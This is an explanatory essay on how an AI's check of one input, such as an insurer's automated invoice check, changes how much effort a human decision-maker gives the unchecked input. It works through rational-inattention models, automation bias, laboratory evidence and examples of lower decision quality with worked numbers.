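# How people divide their effort when an AI has already checked one of two inputs

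## A decision with two inputs, one of them already checked

Many decisions depend on two pieces of evidence, one checked by software and the other by the person who makes the decision. That person has limited time and attention, so the software's report can change how carefully they check the second piece, and therefore what mistakes they make. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists have studied this effect, and they disagree about what causes it and whether to try to correct it.

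Suppose an insurance assessor should pay a claim only if the documents are in order (the invoice is genuine, the dates match, the policy was in force) and the claimant's account of what happened holds up. Before she starts, an AI checks the documents and reports a pass or a fail. Only she can check the account, which takes phone calls, follow-up questions and careful reading while other claims are waiting.

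Insurers already run document checks of this kind. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* describes a system that reads the invoices customers upload, compares fields such as the invoice date and policy number with the policy data, and sends uncertain cases to human experts. The company's German pet insurance business processed 49.7% of claims fully automatically in 2025. The practice is still new elsewhere. In the *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026) by EIOPA, the EU's insurance regulator, nearly two-thirds of the 347 insurers that responded already used generative AI, but most were still at the proof-of-concept stage.

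### What a pass or a fail does to the assessor's belief

The documents are the checked input, X1, and the account is the unchecked input, X2. Each is either positive or negative, and a claim is good only if both are positive. The prior belief, µ, is the probability that a claim is good before anyone has examined either input, which is the probability of the combination (+,+).

Suppose for now that the AI never misreads a document. A fail then settles the matter: the claim is certainly bad, whatever the account would have shown. A pass leaves two possibilities open. Either both inputs are positive, which has probability µ, or only the documents are in order and the account is false, which has probability π(+,−). Bayes' rule gives the updated belief as the share of good claims among those that pass:

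µ+ = µ / (µ + π(+,−))

Two cases show how much depends on π(+,−). In both, half of all claims pass the document check. In case A the account then holds up half the time, and in case B it holds up 80% of the time. Out of 100 claims, that gives:

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Documents fail | 50 | 50 |
| Documents pass, account is false | 25 | 10 |
| Documents pass, account holds up (good claims) | 25 | 40 |
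| Prior belief µ | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| Updated belief µ+ after a pass | 25/50 = 0.5 | 40/50 = 0.8 |

The pass doubles the assessor's belief in both cases. If she then paid without asking anything, she would be right half the time in case A and four times in five in case B. After a pass, µ+ is also the probability that the account holds up, because only the account is still in doubt.

Real document checks are sometimes wrong, so a claim that fails may still be good, and a pass should change her belief less than the formula implies.

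### Errors, uncertainty and the price of looking

The assessor can err by paying a bad claim (a false positive) or refusing a good one (a false negative). A correct decision has a payoff of 1 and a wrong one has a payoff of 0, so both errors count equally. Decision quality is the expected payoff of the final decision, which under this scoring is the share of claims she gets right.

If she makes no effort and has no report from the AI, her best policy in either case is to refuse every claim, since most are bad. In case B that gets 60 claims in 100 right, and all 40 errors are false negatives. With the report, still making no effort, she can pay every claim that passes, which gets 90 right, and all 10 errors are false positives. So the report reduces the number of errors and also changes their kind. In case A, refusing everything gets 75 right, and so does paying every claim that passes, but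 the 25 errors change from false negatives to false positives. The report improves her decisions in case A only if she also looks into the account.

How much looking remains to be done depends on how uncertain she is, and the usual measure of that is entropy. For a belief p that the claim is good, entropy is

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

Her entropy is zero when she is certain and highest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.69 (one bit, in natural logarithms). At 90% confidence it is 0.33. A pass in case B lowers her entropy from 0.67 to 0.50. In case A a pass *raises* it from 0.56 to 0.69, because she had good reason to expect a bad claim and now good and bad are equally likely. The report is still informative in case A, because half the claims fail and her entropy on those drops to zero, which brings the average over all claims down to 0.35. But the claims that pass are harder to judge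 than the typical claim was before the report.

Effort enters through the information cost, λ, which is the amount of payoff given up to remove one unit of uncertainty, measured as entropy. Time pressure and multitasking raise λ. Say a long phone call in case A would leave the assessor 90% sure one way or the other. The call would reduce entropy from 0.693 to 0.325, or by about 0.37 units, and raise decision quality from 0.5 to 0.9. If λ is 0.5, the cost of her effort is 0.18, so the net value (decision quality minus the cost of her effort) is 0.72 and the call is worth making. On a bad afternoon when λ is 2, the cost of her effort is 0.74 and the net value is 0.16, so she would do better to guess, which has a net value of 0.5.

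Her employer may want the call on both afternoons, because it counts the 0.9 but not the 0.74. In *Does AI Help or Harm?*, Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) also judge AI advice by decision quality alone, which they call gross utility, because the effort is often private and an outside analyst can hardly observe it.

### Offloading and automation bias

Psychologists have two terms for what the assessor might do with the AI's report, and only one implies a fault. The neutral one, cognitive offloading, means handing part of a mental task to a tool to reduce one's own effort. Wahn, Schmitz and colleagues (2023), in *Offloading under cognitive load*, give the example of a driver who lets a navigation app find the route and so can attend to the traffic. An assessor who never opens the invoices because the AI has read them is offloading, as the company intended when it bought the AI.

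Automation bias is using a machine's output in place of one's own search for evidence, so that the machine's errors pass into the decision. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions, quotes the wording most researchers start from, in which Mosier and colleagues describe automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Their definition covers errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, and errors of commission, where a person follows a wrong recommendation. An assessor makes an omission error if she pays a claim because the AI overlooked a forged invoice, and a commission error if she refuses a claim because the AI rejected a genuine invoice. She may also let a pass on the documents replace her own look at the account, and so pay a false claim even though the AI made no mistake.

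Other definitions differ in emphasis. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes automation bias as over-relying on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's text, requires that people who oversee high-risk systems can remain aware of a tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying" on the output. Someone who discounts contrary evidence has seen it, whereas someone who relied on an automated cue instead of searching has not. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* cites studies of both failures. Some tie commission errors to reduced checking, while in others some people followed wrong advice after looking at all the relevant information. Both failures are called automation bias, but they probably need different remedies.

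### A divided task and a second opinion

The assessor and the AI divide the task, so each examines something the other does not. In research, at least, it is far more common for the AI to give a second opinion, judging the same thing as the person. Allianz describes its Insurance Copilot tool in roughly this way, with the AI offering recommendations and insights and the claims handler verifying the information and making the final decision.

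People have different reasons to look in the two arrangements. With a second opinion, looking for oneself is a check on the AI, and that check is worth less when the AI is better. With a divided task, a phone call about the account does little to show whether the AI misread an invoice. The account also matters more after a pass, because before it, half of the accounts she might have investigated belonged to claims that would fail anyway. So if people look less after hearing a second opinion, that may be sensible, but it doesn't follow that they would, or should, look less at an input the AI never checked.

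Most of the experimental evidence concerns second opinions. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made a complete decision, and the person usually had the last word. Only three experiments assigned separate sub-tasks to each in advance. Across decision tasks, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.27 standard deviations. The three experiments with separate sub-tasks averaged a gain of 0.22, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could be a benefit or a harm.

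Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried both formats on the 191 questions where OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was least confident. For the second opinion, participants saw the model's two likeliest answers with a short explanation of each. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about level with the model alone at 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 percentage points where the model's suggestions were right and did not improve significantly where they were wrong. In the other format, the model split each question into sub-tasks and passed the ones it was unsure of to people. That raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long passages and by 10 on factual search. It did not raise accuracy on spotting deception, perhaps because the sub-tasks covered what a conversation was about but not whether someone in it was deceiving. Each of these figures is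 based on roughly thirty questions at most. The work was also not cleanly divided, because people saw the model's proposed answers to their sub-tasks and the model assembled the final answer.

Wahn and colleagues studied a cleaner division of work. Their participants watched 19 identical objects move around a screen for 11 seconds and tried to keep track of up to six targets. Working alone, they chose to track 3.42 targets on average. When a computer partner would track the rest, they chose 2.68 and tracked those more accurately. Here the person handles one part and the machine another, but the points add up, so the person learns nothing about their own targets from the computer's success. For the assessor, the account is decisive if the documents pass and irrelevant if they fail. This dependence makes her problem interesting, and it is the feature that experiments have studied least.

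### Four views of what the assessor does next

One view is that people ration attention sensibly, looking further only while a better decision is worth the effort. Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt (2024), in *Human and Machine*, apply this idea in a model of the same two-input decision. A second view is that such rationing can be sensible for the assessor but leave someone else, such as her employer or an honest claimant, worse off. Many psychologists instead see reliance as a lapse of monitoring. Skitka and colleagues, quoted in *Black Box Warning*, write that automated cues make people less likely to "put forth the cognitive effort to seek out other diagnostic information". A fourth view is that people give the machine's answer more or less influence than its accuracy warrants, however hard they have looked.

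A single result often fits several of these explanations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, which either sensible rationing or lax monitoring could explain. People with more favourable attitudes to AI were also less likely to correct them, which seems more like misweighing.

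The views differ on effort, errors and remedies. If the assessor rations her attention sensibly, her effort after a pass should depend on how uncertain she still is, and so differ between case A and case B. If she is monitoring poorly, she would look less in both cases. If she misweighs the pass, her effort may not change at all. Sensible rationing can produce more false positives even as total errors fall, while poor monitoring lets the machine's own mistakes through. Misweighing can cause errors in either direction, including refusals of good claims because a pass changed her belief less than it should have.

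The right remedy depends on the cause. If a company thinks its assessor misjudges the AI's reliability, it will want to change what the screen shows her. If it thinks she has stopped looking, it will redesign the task so that she has to look. If she is sensibly saving effort that the company wants her to make, better information will not help much, and the company has to make the phone call worth the effort to her. And if saving that effort does more good than the resulting errors do harm, counting everyone the errors affect, the company should not intervene.

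## The view that people ration their attention sensibly

Economists call the sensible rationing of attention "rational inattention". In the model that Boyacı and colleagues base on it, the AI's report requires no effort from the assessor, arrives before she starts work and, in the basic version, is never wrong. She knows what the report means and updates her belief by Bayes' rule. Under these assumptions, the model gives definite values for her effort and for both kinds of error.

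### How sure she needs to be

The assessor chooses how sure to become before she decides. She can adjust this as finely as she likes, by glancing at the file or phoning for two minutes or twenty. The payoffs and the information cost λ work as before.

Suppose she starts at 50:50 and looks until she is sure with probability q, one way or the other. She will be right with probability q, and the look will have cost her λ[H(0.5) − H(q)]. It pays to become surer until a little more accuracy no longer covers its cost. Setting the derivative of q + λH(q) to zero gives the stopping point:

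ln(q/(1 − q)) = 1/λ, so q = e^(1/λ) / (e^(1/λ) + 1)

She stops when the odds reach e^(1/λ) to 1. At λ = 1 that is 2.7 to 1, or 73.1% sure. At λ = 0.5 she goes on until she is 88% sure, so the long phone call described earlier, which left her 90% sure, was close to ideal. On the bad afternoon, when λ was 2, the best alternative to that call would have been a short one that left her 62% sure. It would have had a net value of 0.56, against 0.5 for a guess.

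The same q applies if she starts from some other belief, as long as it lies between 1 − q and q. She looks until her belief rises to q, and pays, or falls to 1 − q, and refuses. Her starting belief affects how often she ends up paying, but not how sure she is when she stops. If she starts outside this band, she is already surer than any worthwhile look would make her, so she decides at once. The edges of the band are the model's two belief thresholds:

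lower threshold = 1 / (e^(1/λ) + 1)

upper threshold = e^(1/λ) / (e^(1/λ) + 1)

Between the thresholds her accuracy is therefore constant at q, whatever the prior belief. Below the lower one she refuses everything and is right with probability 1 − µ, and above the upper one she pays everything and is right with probability µ. Her effort cost is zero outside the band. Inside it, the cost is

λ[H(µ) − φ(λ)], where φ(λ) = ln(e^(1/λ) + 1) − (1/λ) · e^(1/λ) / (e^(1/λ) + 1)

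The expression for φ(λ) is just H(q) written out, the entropy she still has when she stops.

The error rates follow from the fact that her final beliefs must average out to the belief she started with. If she pays a share s of claims, then sq + (1 − s)(1 − q) = µ, which fixes s. A fraction 1 − q of the claims she pays are bad, and the same fraction of those she refuses are good. As shares of all claims, the errors inside the band are

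false positives = [µ(e^(1/λ) + 1) − 1] / (e^(2/λ) − 1)

false negatives = [e^(1/λ) − µ(e^(1/λ) + 1)] / (e^(2/λ) − 1)

Inside the band, false positives and false negatives add up to 1 − q. Outside it, only one kind of error is possible. Refusing everything produces µ false negatives, and paying everything produces 1 − µ false positives.

### The two cases at λ = 1

At λ = 1 the thresholds are 0.269 and 0.731, and φ is 0.582.

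In case A the prior belief is 0.25, just below the lower threshold. Without the AI, the assessor refuses every claim unread and is right 75% of the time. A pass from the AI moves her belief to 0.5, in the middle of the band, so she looks until she is 73.1% sure. That takes 0.693 − 0.582 = 0.111 of effort for each claim that passes. The half of claims that fail take no effort and produce no errors. Averaged over all claims, her effort is 0.055 and her accuracy is (100% + 73.1%)/2, or 86.6%.

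In case B, she starts with a 0.4 probability that a claim should be paid, which is inside the band where she looks. Without the AI, she looks at every claim, using 0.673 − 0.582 = 0.091 nats of attention on each, and is right 73.1% of the time. When the AI passes a claim, the probability rises to 0.8, above the upper threshold, so she pays without looking. She is right on 80% of the passes and all of the fails.

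| | Case A, alone | Case A, with AI | Case B, alone | Case B, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort cost | 0 | 0.055 | 0.091 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 75% | 86.6% | 73.1% | 90% |
| False positives | 0 | 6.7% | 7.6% | 10% |
| False negatives | 25% | 6.7% | 19.3% | 0 |
| Claims paid | 0 | 25% | 28.4% | 50% |
| Net value | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.90 |

The AI is equally reliable in both cases and passes the same number of claims, but the assessor starts making phone calls in case A and stops in case B. Someone who watched only case B would see her stop making her own enquiries as soon as the AI was introduced, and might well call it automation bias. In the model, she stops because she is 80% sure and another call is no longer worth making.

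### When the AI gives her more to do

The report saves her effort on failed claims, which need no further work, but claims that pass may need more, as in case A, where a pass leaves her more uncertain. Which effect is larger depends on λ. The effort figures below, again averaged over all claims, come from the formula above.

| λ | Case A, alone | Case A, with AI | Case B, alone | Case B, with AI |
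|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.118 | 0.075 | 0.146 | 0.051 |
| 0.5 | 0.099 | 0.082 | 0.154 | 0.034 |
| 0.75 | 0.038 | 0.068 | 0.121 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.055 | 0.091 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.030 | 0.020 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.012 | 0 | 0 |

When paying attention is easy (low λ), the AI reduces the assessor's effort in both cases. In case A, it increases her effort once λ passes about 0.59. By then, an assessor without the AI is close to giving up on these claims, and at λ = 0.91 she refuses them all unread. A pass from the AI gives the assessor a reason to open the file. The extra effort peaks at about 0.06 when λ = 0.91, and shrinks as λ rises further.

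Whether a reversal is possible depends on how uncertain she is after a pass. If she is less uncertain than she was at the start, as in case B, the AI does not add to her effort at any λ. If she is more uncertain, the AI adds to her effort whenever λ is above some threshold.

At a very high λ she makes little or no effort, with or without the AI. Someone who starts from a belief p stops looking once λ exceeds 1/|ln(p/(1 − p))|. In case B that happens at 0.72 after a pass and at 2.47 without the AI. In case A a pass leaves her at exactly 0.5, where even the smallest look is worth something, so her effort falls towards zero as λ rises but never reaches it. If a pass had left her at 0.55, she would have stopped looking at a λ of about 5.

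This qualifies a claim in ESMT Berlin's *Workplace machine learning improves accuracy, but increases human's workload, too* (2023), a press release about the research. According to the release, machines add most to people's workload when people are short of time or multitasking, so using AI to relieve the pressure can backfire. That is right for moderate pressure and for cases like A, but under extreme pressure there is hardly any effort left to increase. The word "backfire" could also mislead, because the assessor's net value never falls in this model. In case A at λ = 1, it rises from 0.75 to 0.81, even after subtracting the extra effort. She works more because the extra effort is now worthwhile, though this would still disappoint a manager who bought the AI to save hours.

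### Why accuracy does not fall, and when false positives rise

Boyacı and colleagues prove that the AI never lowers the assessor's accuracy in this model, because her standard for stopping depends only on λ. Suppose that without the AI she would have looked at claims and been right with probability q. After a pass, she either looks until she reaches q again or is already above it, and after a fail she is certain. If she would have decided without looking, she can still make the same decision after a pass, and she changes it only when she has reason to think another is more likely to be right. With two states and two possible decisions, as here, the result holds for a wider class of attention costs than entropy.

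This does depend on her being able to buy information in any amount. The authors show in their electronic companion what can happen when she can't. Suppose she can only buy a standard test that gives the right answer 70% of the time and costs 0.1. Starting from 50:50, she takes the test and is right 70% of the time. Now suppose the AI passes five-sixths of claims, and a pass raises her belief to 0.6. Taking the test would raise her accuracy from 60% to 70%, which exactly matches its cost, so she is indifferent, and the authors have her skip it. She is right about every claim that fails, so her overall accuracy is 5/6 × 0.6 + 1/6 × 1 = 66.7%, lower than without the AI. Her accuracy would fall even without this tie. If a pass raised her belief to 0.61, she would prefer to skip the test, and her accuracy would be 68%.

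The difference is in her standard for stopping. With a single fixed test, she may decide at 61% confidence even though the test would have made her right 70% of the time. This cannot happen in the main model, where she decides without looking only if she is already surer than a look would make her.

Boyacı and colleagues reject the fixed-test model because of this example, finding it "not credible" that free and perfectly accurate information would make someone less accurate. But an assessor's enquiries are often all-or-nothing, such as a call to a garage or a visit to a flooded kitchen, and the assessor in the example acts rationally. Her net value rises from 0.60 to 0.68 because she no longer spends effort on the test. The loss of accuracy affects whoever cares about the decision but does not do the work of making it. Chen and colleagues also find that AI advice can lower decision quality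 in decisions more general than those with two states and two actions.

False positives can rise even when accuracy improves. If an assessor looks at claims both before the AI arrives and after a pass, she pays at the same level of confidence in both situations, so at λ = 1 about 27% of the claims she pays are bad. She pays more claims with the AI's help, so she pays more bad ones. False positives also rise if she used to refuse all claims and now pays at least some of them after a pass, as in case A.

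If she used to look but now pays every claim the AI passes without reading it, as in case B, the effect on false positives depends on her prior belief. When λ is 1 and a pass leaves her 80% sure, false positives rise only if her prior was below 0.47. At a prior of 0.5, for example, they fall from 13.4% to 12.5%, because the AI catches enough bad claims that she would have paid by mistake. If she used to pay every claim, the AI can only reduce false positives. With a prior of 0.8 and a belief of 0.9 after a pass, they drop from 20% to 8.9%.

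False negatives never rise in the basic model, because the AI never fails a good claim and a pass only makes the person deciding more willing to pay. In the press release's medical example, when a disease is rare, a doctor who is short of time misses fewer sick patients with the AI's help, but she works harder and diagnoses the disease in more people who don't have it.

### Unequal stakes, a third verdict and an AI that makes mistakes

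Insurers rarely count the two errors equally. In the companion, Boyacı and colleagues let δ stand for the value of getting a bad claim right, relative to a value of 1 for getting a good claim right. The thresholds become

lower = (1 − e^(−δ/λ)) / (e^(1/λ) − e^(−δ/λ)), upper = e^(1/λ) × lower

With λ = 1 and δ = 1.5, the edges of the band are 0.311 and 0.846. In case B, a pass leaves the assessor's belief at 0.8, which is now inside the band, so she looks at passed claims instead of paying them all unread. This has an average cost of 0.027 per claim, and she refuses about 9% of the passes. False positives fall from 10% to 7.0%, while false negatives increase by 1.3 percentage points.

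The AI still increases her false positives, and by more than before. Without it, the higher stakes would have made her so reluctant to pay that only 2.5% of claims became false positives. The AI now adds 4.5 percentage points, compared with 2.4 when the stakes were equal. More generally, the companion shows that a higher δ widens the range of beliefs over which the AI increases false positives. Her accuracy is also no longer constant when the stakes are unequal. She now pays when she is 84.6% sure and refuses when she is only 68.9% sure, so her overall accuracy depends on how often she does each.

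Raising all the stakes together has the same effect as lowering λ, the cost of attention. Doubling the value of every correct decision, like halving λ, would raise her accuracy inside the band from 73% to 88%.

Another extension adds a third state. A claim is good if both inputs are positive, bad if both are negative and "moderate" if they conflict, in which case the right decision might be to refer it to a colleague. The AI can rule out one of the three states but can never settle a claim by itself. A full analysis would have to cover 63 combinations of beliefs, compared with six in the basic model, so the paper analyses the symmetric version, in which good and bad claims are equally common.

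Suppose 20% of claims are good, 20% are bad and 60% are moderate, with λ = 1. Without the AI, the assessor refers every claim and is right 60% of the time. Whatever the AI reports, she is left with two possibilities, one 40% likely and the other 60%, and looking into the claim becomes worthwhile. Her effort rises from 0 to 0.091 and her accuracy rises to 73.1%. Wrong referrals fall from 40% to 19.3% of claims, while wrong payments and wrong refusals each rise from 0 to 3.8%. Her effort can therefore rise after any report, not only after a pass, if she would otherwise have chosen the middle option.

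The companion also covers an AI that makes mistakes and, through a trust parameter, an assessor who doubts an AI that makes none. Suppose half of all claims are good, and the AI's report is wrong 30% of the time for good and bad claims alike. A pass moves the assessor's belief that the claim is good to 0.7, and a fail moves it to 0.3. At λ = 1 both are inside the band, so she looks in either case and stops when she is 73.1% sure, just as she would have done without the AI. Her accuracy and both error rates don't change. Her effort drops from 0.111 to 0.029, and the reduction equals the effort she would have needed to get the AI's information herself.

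This is complete effort crowding-out. The company bought a tool that is right 70% of the time, and all the benefit went to the assessor as saved effort. If the company judged the tool by the quality of decisions, it would conclude that the tool did nothing. An imperfect AI can also increase false negatives, because an assessor who would otherwise have paid every claim may now refuse good claims that the AI wrongly failed.

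### A single price for the whole answer

In the basic model, the assessor gathers information about whether the claim is good, rather than about the documents or the account separately. This distinction matters a good deal without the AI, but it makes no difference once the AI has passed the documents, because only the account is still in doubt.

Learning for certain whether a case A claim is good removes 0.56 units of entropy, and the model counts only that reduction as effort. An assessor who had to settle the documents first and then the account would remove 0.69 units on the documents and another 0.69 on the half of claims whose documents passed, an average of 1.04 per claim. The model lets her avoid the extra effort because she can in principle learn whether the claim is good without learning which input was at fault. Someone who has to open invoices and phone people usually can't do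 that, so the model probably understates the effort of working alone.

It also does not describe how an unaided assessor divides her time between the two inputs, so a change in total effort can hide a different change in her effort on the account. In case A at λ = 0.5, her effort cost falls from 0.099 to 0.082 when the AI is introduced, and all of the 0.082 goes on the account. If more than a sixth of the original effort went on checking documents, she now examines the account more than before. An experiment that recorded only total time would show this as crowding-out.

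The model also treats all bad claims alike, whether one input is at fault or both. This is harmless if effort follows entropy, because the effort needed to tell good claims from bad ones then doesn't depend on how many kinds of bad claims there are or how closely they resemble good ones. Experiments have tested this assumption about effort.

### What laboratory tests have found

In *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, Dean and Neligh (2018) showed people 100 red and blue balls on a screen and asked them to choose between options whose payoffs depended on how many were red. There was no time limit, so anyone could have counted the balls and been right every time. Few people did, and their mistakes measure how much attention they were willing to give the task.

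One of the experiments, with 28 participants, resembles case A. People could take 50 points for certain or an alternative that paid slightly more if there were 51 red balls and less if there were 49. The possible gain was so small that counting was hardly worthwhile. The experimenters then added a gamble that paid 100 points if there were 49 red balls and nothing if there were 51. When there were 51, the share of people choosing the original alternative rose from 28.3% to 55.6%. If attention were fixed, adding an option could only have drawn choices away from the old ones. The gamble made it worth counting the red balls, and people who did so also used the count to choose between the original two options. A pass in case A is supposed to work similarly, by making it worth reading a claim that the assessor would otherwise have refused unread.

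Another experiment varied the reward for a correct answer. Rewards were in points, each worth a one-in-a-hundred chance of winning $40. The 52 participants were right 67% of the time when a correct answer earned 5 points and 75% of the time when it earned 95. For 81% of them, the pattern of choices was consistent with weighing the reward against some cost of attention. But the pattern was not consistent with entropy costs. Under the stopping rule above, someone who is 67% accurate for 5 points should be 99.7% accurate for 40 points, but actual accuracy was about 71%. Averaging over different people exaggerates the gap, but it also appears when each person is analyzed separately. Of 221 comparisons between two reward levels, accuracy rose significantly more slowly than entropy costs imply in 66, and significantly faster in only 8.

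The participants also differed greatly. Some stayed near 50% whatever the reward, and others were close to perfect even for 5 points. If assessors differ in the same way, the same AI report could reduce one assessor's effort and increase another's, as it does in case A at λ = 0.5 and λ = 1.

Another 54 people took part in a direct test of the belief thresholds. They did the task with a prior probability of 50%, which showed how sure they were when they stopped looking, and then with priors of 60%, 75% and 85%. Anyone whose stopping point was below the new prior should not have looked at all and should always have chosen the likelier answer. Only about 30% did so, compared with between 0 and 13% of the people who should have kept looking. Those who should have kept looking stopped at roughly the same confidence as before, as constant accuracy requires, with one clear exception in six comparisons.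 As Dean and Neligh point out, if some screens were easier than others, people would occasionally look when the theory predicts they wouldn't, so the 30% is best treated as a minimum. Even so, where the model predicts exactly zero effort, as it does for case B with the AI, it is safer to predict only that effort falls.

The assumption that all bad claims are alike did worst. In an experiment with 23 people and 8 to 20 possible numbers of red balls, payment depended only on which side of the midpoint the number was on. People made more mistakes near the midpoint, and each additional ball away from it raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points. Under entropy costs, they should have been equally accurate at every number.

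This suggests that the assessor can recognise a false claim more easily when both the documents and the account are false than when only the account is. The AI removes the first kind and leaves her with the second. If so, each unit of information takes her more effort to acquire after the AI has passed the documents than before, and the model overestimates how accurately she will judge the claims that pass.

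In the version they published in the *Journal of Political Economy*, Dean and Neligh (2023) conclude that people do adjust their attention to incentives, but that their costs are not proportional to entropy. The results of the two-input model depend on entropy to different degrees:

| Result | Does it need entropy costs? |
|---|---|
| A pass can prompt someone to look who would otherwise have refused unread | No. It needs only a band of beliefs in which looking is worthwhile |
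| Accuracy is constant inside the band | Not entropy itself, but the cost must be an average change in some measure of uncertainty that treats good and bad alike |
| The exact thresholds, effort costs and error rates | Yes |
| Accuracy rises steeply when the stakes rise or λ falls | Yes, and the data contradict it |
| All bad claims count as one state | Yes, and the data contradict it |

So we can be more confident about the directions in cases A and B than about the sizes. Because people respond weakly to rewards, a company that doubled the stakes for its assessors should expect a much smaller increase than the one from 73% to 88%.

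Extra effort also doesn't always improve accuracy. In *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning*, Caplin, Martin and colleagues (2025) reanalysed earlier experiments to see whether people have a fixed capacity for attention or give more of it when the reward is higher. Accuracy rose with the reward when people counted balls or picked out the most common shape, but it didn't clearly rise when they judged the size of an angle. They may have reached the limit of what they could see even when the reward was low. Checking dates against a policy is probably more like counting balls, but judging over the phone whether someone is telling the truth may be more like judging an angle. If it is, neither a lighter workload nor a higher reward would make the assessor much better at it.

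The order of events also matters. In the model, people receive the report before choosing how much effort to make. *Does Free Information Provision Crowd Out Costly Information Acquisition?* reports that promising people free information later led them to buy more information in the meantime. An assessor who starts on the account while the document check is still running might therefore behave quite differently from one who already has the result.

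*A Check for Rational Inattention* (Howard, 2024) examined how well people ration attention outside the laboratory. It used millions of online chess moves to compare the benefit of thinking longer, a better move, with the drawback, less time for later moves. Strong players balanced the two. Weaker players spent too long on their moves, and players who were short of time were further from the ideal balance. This is a difficulty for the model because its most surprising prediction, that a helpful AI makes people work harder, applies to people under pressure, who seem to ration attention least well.

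People may also misjudge how much effort attention takes. In *Is Attention Produced Optimally?*, Bronchetti, Kessler and colleagues (2023) measured how much people would pay to make a task less demanding. People offered more when accuracy earned them more, but the increase was smaller than it would have been if they had known how much effort the task took, and experience and feedback did not reliably correct this. An assessor who misjudges how tiring a phone call is could weigh effort against benefit every time and still make too many calls, or too few.

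## The view that saved effort can be paid for by others

The assessor makes the phone calls, but other people bear most of the consequences when she gets a claim wrong. Her employer pays false claims, and honest claimants go without money they are owed. Similarly, a doctor does the testing, and her patients live with the result. If an AI's report leads either of them to investigate less, she gets the full benefit of the saved effort, while others bear the consequences of any extra errors.

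An AI's signal can make decisions worse even if the person receiving it is fully rational and cares about the outcome. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) gives the usual view, that an informative signal "cannot reduce decision quality" if the person shares the organisation's goals and reasons by Bayes' rule. That is true if her other information is fixed, but it can be false in Chen and colleagues' model, where she decides what else to find out after hearing from the AI. She values every outcome exactly as the evaluator does, and differs only in also counting her own effort.

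### Decision quality as a function of belief

For a given starting belief, let G be the quality of her decision when she looks as much as is best for her. In the assessor's model, G is her accuracy, which is constant across the range of beliefs where she looks and rises to 1 on either side of it.

An AI's report shifts her starting belief to one of several new beliefs, which must average out to the original. Quality with the AI is therefore the average of G over the new beliefs. In case A at λ = 1, the AI raises quality from G(0.25) = 0.75 to 0.866, the average of G(0) = 1 and G(0.5) = 0.731. On a graph, that average lies on the straight line joining the two points, and the AI helps because the line is above the curve there.

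A curve is convex if it never rises above a line joining any two of its points. If G is convex, no AI report can lower quality, whatever the prior belief. Chen and colleagues prove that if G is not convex, some AI with only two possible reports will lower quality for some prior. One can build such an AI by finding two points on the curve whose joining line dips below it, then designing the reports so that each moves her to the belief at one of those points.

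They also prove that G is always convex when there are two states. If she does not look, G is the expected payoff of the best available action. Each action's expected payoff is a straight line when plotted against her belief, and the highest of several straight lines forms a convex curve. Looking replaces stretches of that curve with straight lines between the beliefs at which she would stop, which keeps it convex. The proof holds for any number of actions, any payoffs and any attention cost that equals the average fall in some measure of uncertainty. With two states there is only one question to investigate, so the AI can change how much she investigates but not which question she investigates.

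The guarantee holds only for people who weigh the two errors as the assessor does. In case A at λ = 1, the AI reduces false negatives (wrongful refusals) by 18.3 percentage points and increases false positives (wrongful payments) by 6.7 points. An employer who minds a wrongful payment more than 2.7 times as much as a wrongful refusal is worse off, even though the assessor's accuracy has risen.

### A doctor who stops testing

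With three states, quality can fall even by her own standard. In Chen and colleagues' example, a doctor must decide whether to treat each patient. Treatment is worth 3 if the patient is severely ill, 1 if the patient is at low risk, and −3 if the patient has a contraindication. Not treating is worth 0. Out of 1,000 patients, 100 are severe, 300 are low-risk and 600 have the contraindication. Treating all of them would do more harm than good, so without tests she would treat nobody. At λ = 1, though, some testing is worthwhile.

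The AI then identifies every severe patient perfectly and reveals nothing else. The example's treatment probabilities give these numbers:

| Kind of patient | Number | Doctor alone treats | Doctor with AI treats | Value of treating each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 100 | 86 | 100 | 3 |
| Low-risk | 300 | 133 | 0 | 1 |
| Contraindicated | 600 | 9 | 0 | −3 |

Working alone, she achieves a decision quality of 0.364 per patient. Subtracting 0.244 for the effort of testing leaves a net value of 0.120. With the AI, she treats the severe patients at once. Treatment would help a third of the other 900. Under the threshold formula for unequal stakes, she should test only if that share is at least 0.356, so she stops testing and treats none of them. Quality falls to 0.300, but net value rises to 0.300 because she no longer makes any effort.

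The AI directly improves care by finding 14 severe patients she would have missed and sparing 9 patients a harmful treatment. Together these gains are worth 69 units, but 133 low-risk patients go without a treatment that would have helped them, so overall quality falls by 64 units per 1,000 patients, or 17.6%. Her tests used to find both severe and low-risk patients, and finding the severe ones made the effort worthwhile. Once the AI has identified those, she no longer considers it worth searching for the low-risk patients alone.

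The same example works for an insurance assessor who decides which claims to send for a fraud investigation. Forged invoices correspond to severe illness, exaggerated accounts with genuine invoices to low risk, and honest claims to the contraindicated patients, because investigating honest claims causes delay and complaints. The AI reads the invoices and catches every forgery. When the invoices pass, the assessor learns nothing about which of the remaining accounts are exaggerated, yet she stops examining them because the invoices had been her reason for looking at the accounts. This can't happen in cases A and B, where all bad claims are equally costly.

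How much quality falls depends on the information cost. Applying the same formulas to other values of λ gives:

| λ | Quality, doctor alone | Quality, with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.592 | 0.589 |
| 0.5 | 0.533 | 0.505 |
| 0.8 | 0.434 | 0.362 |
| 1 | 0.364 | 0.300 |
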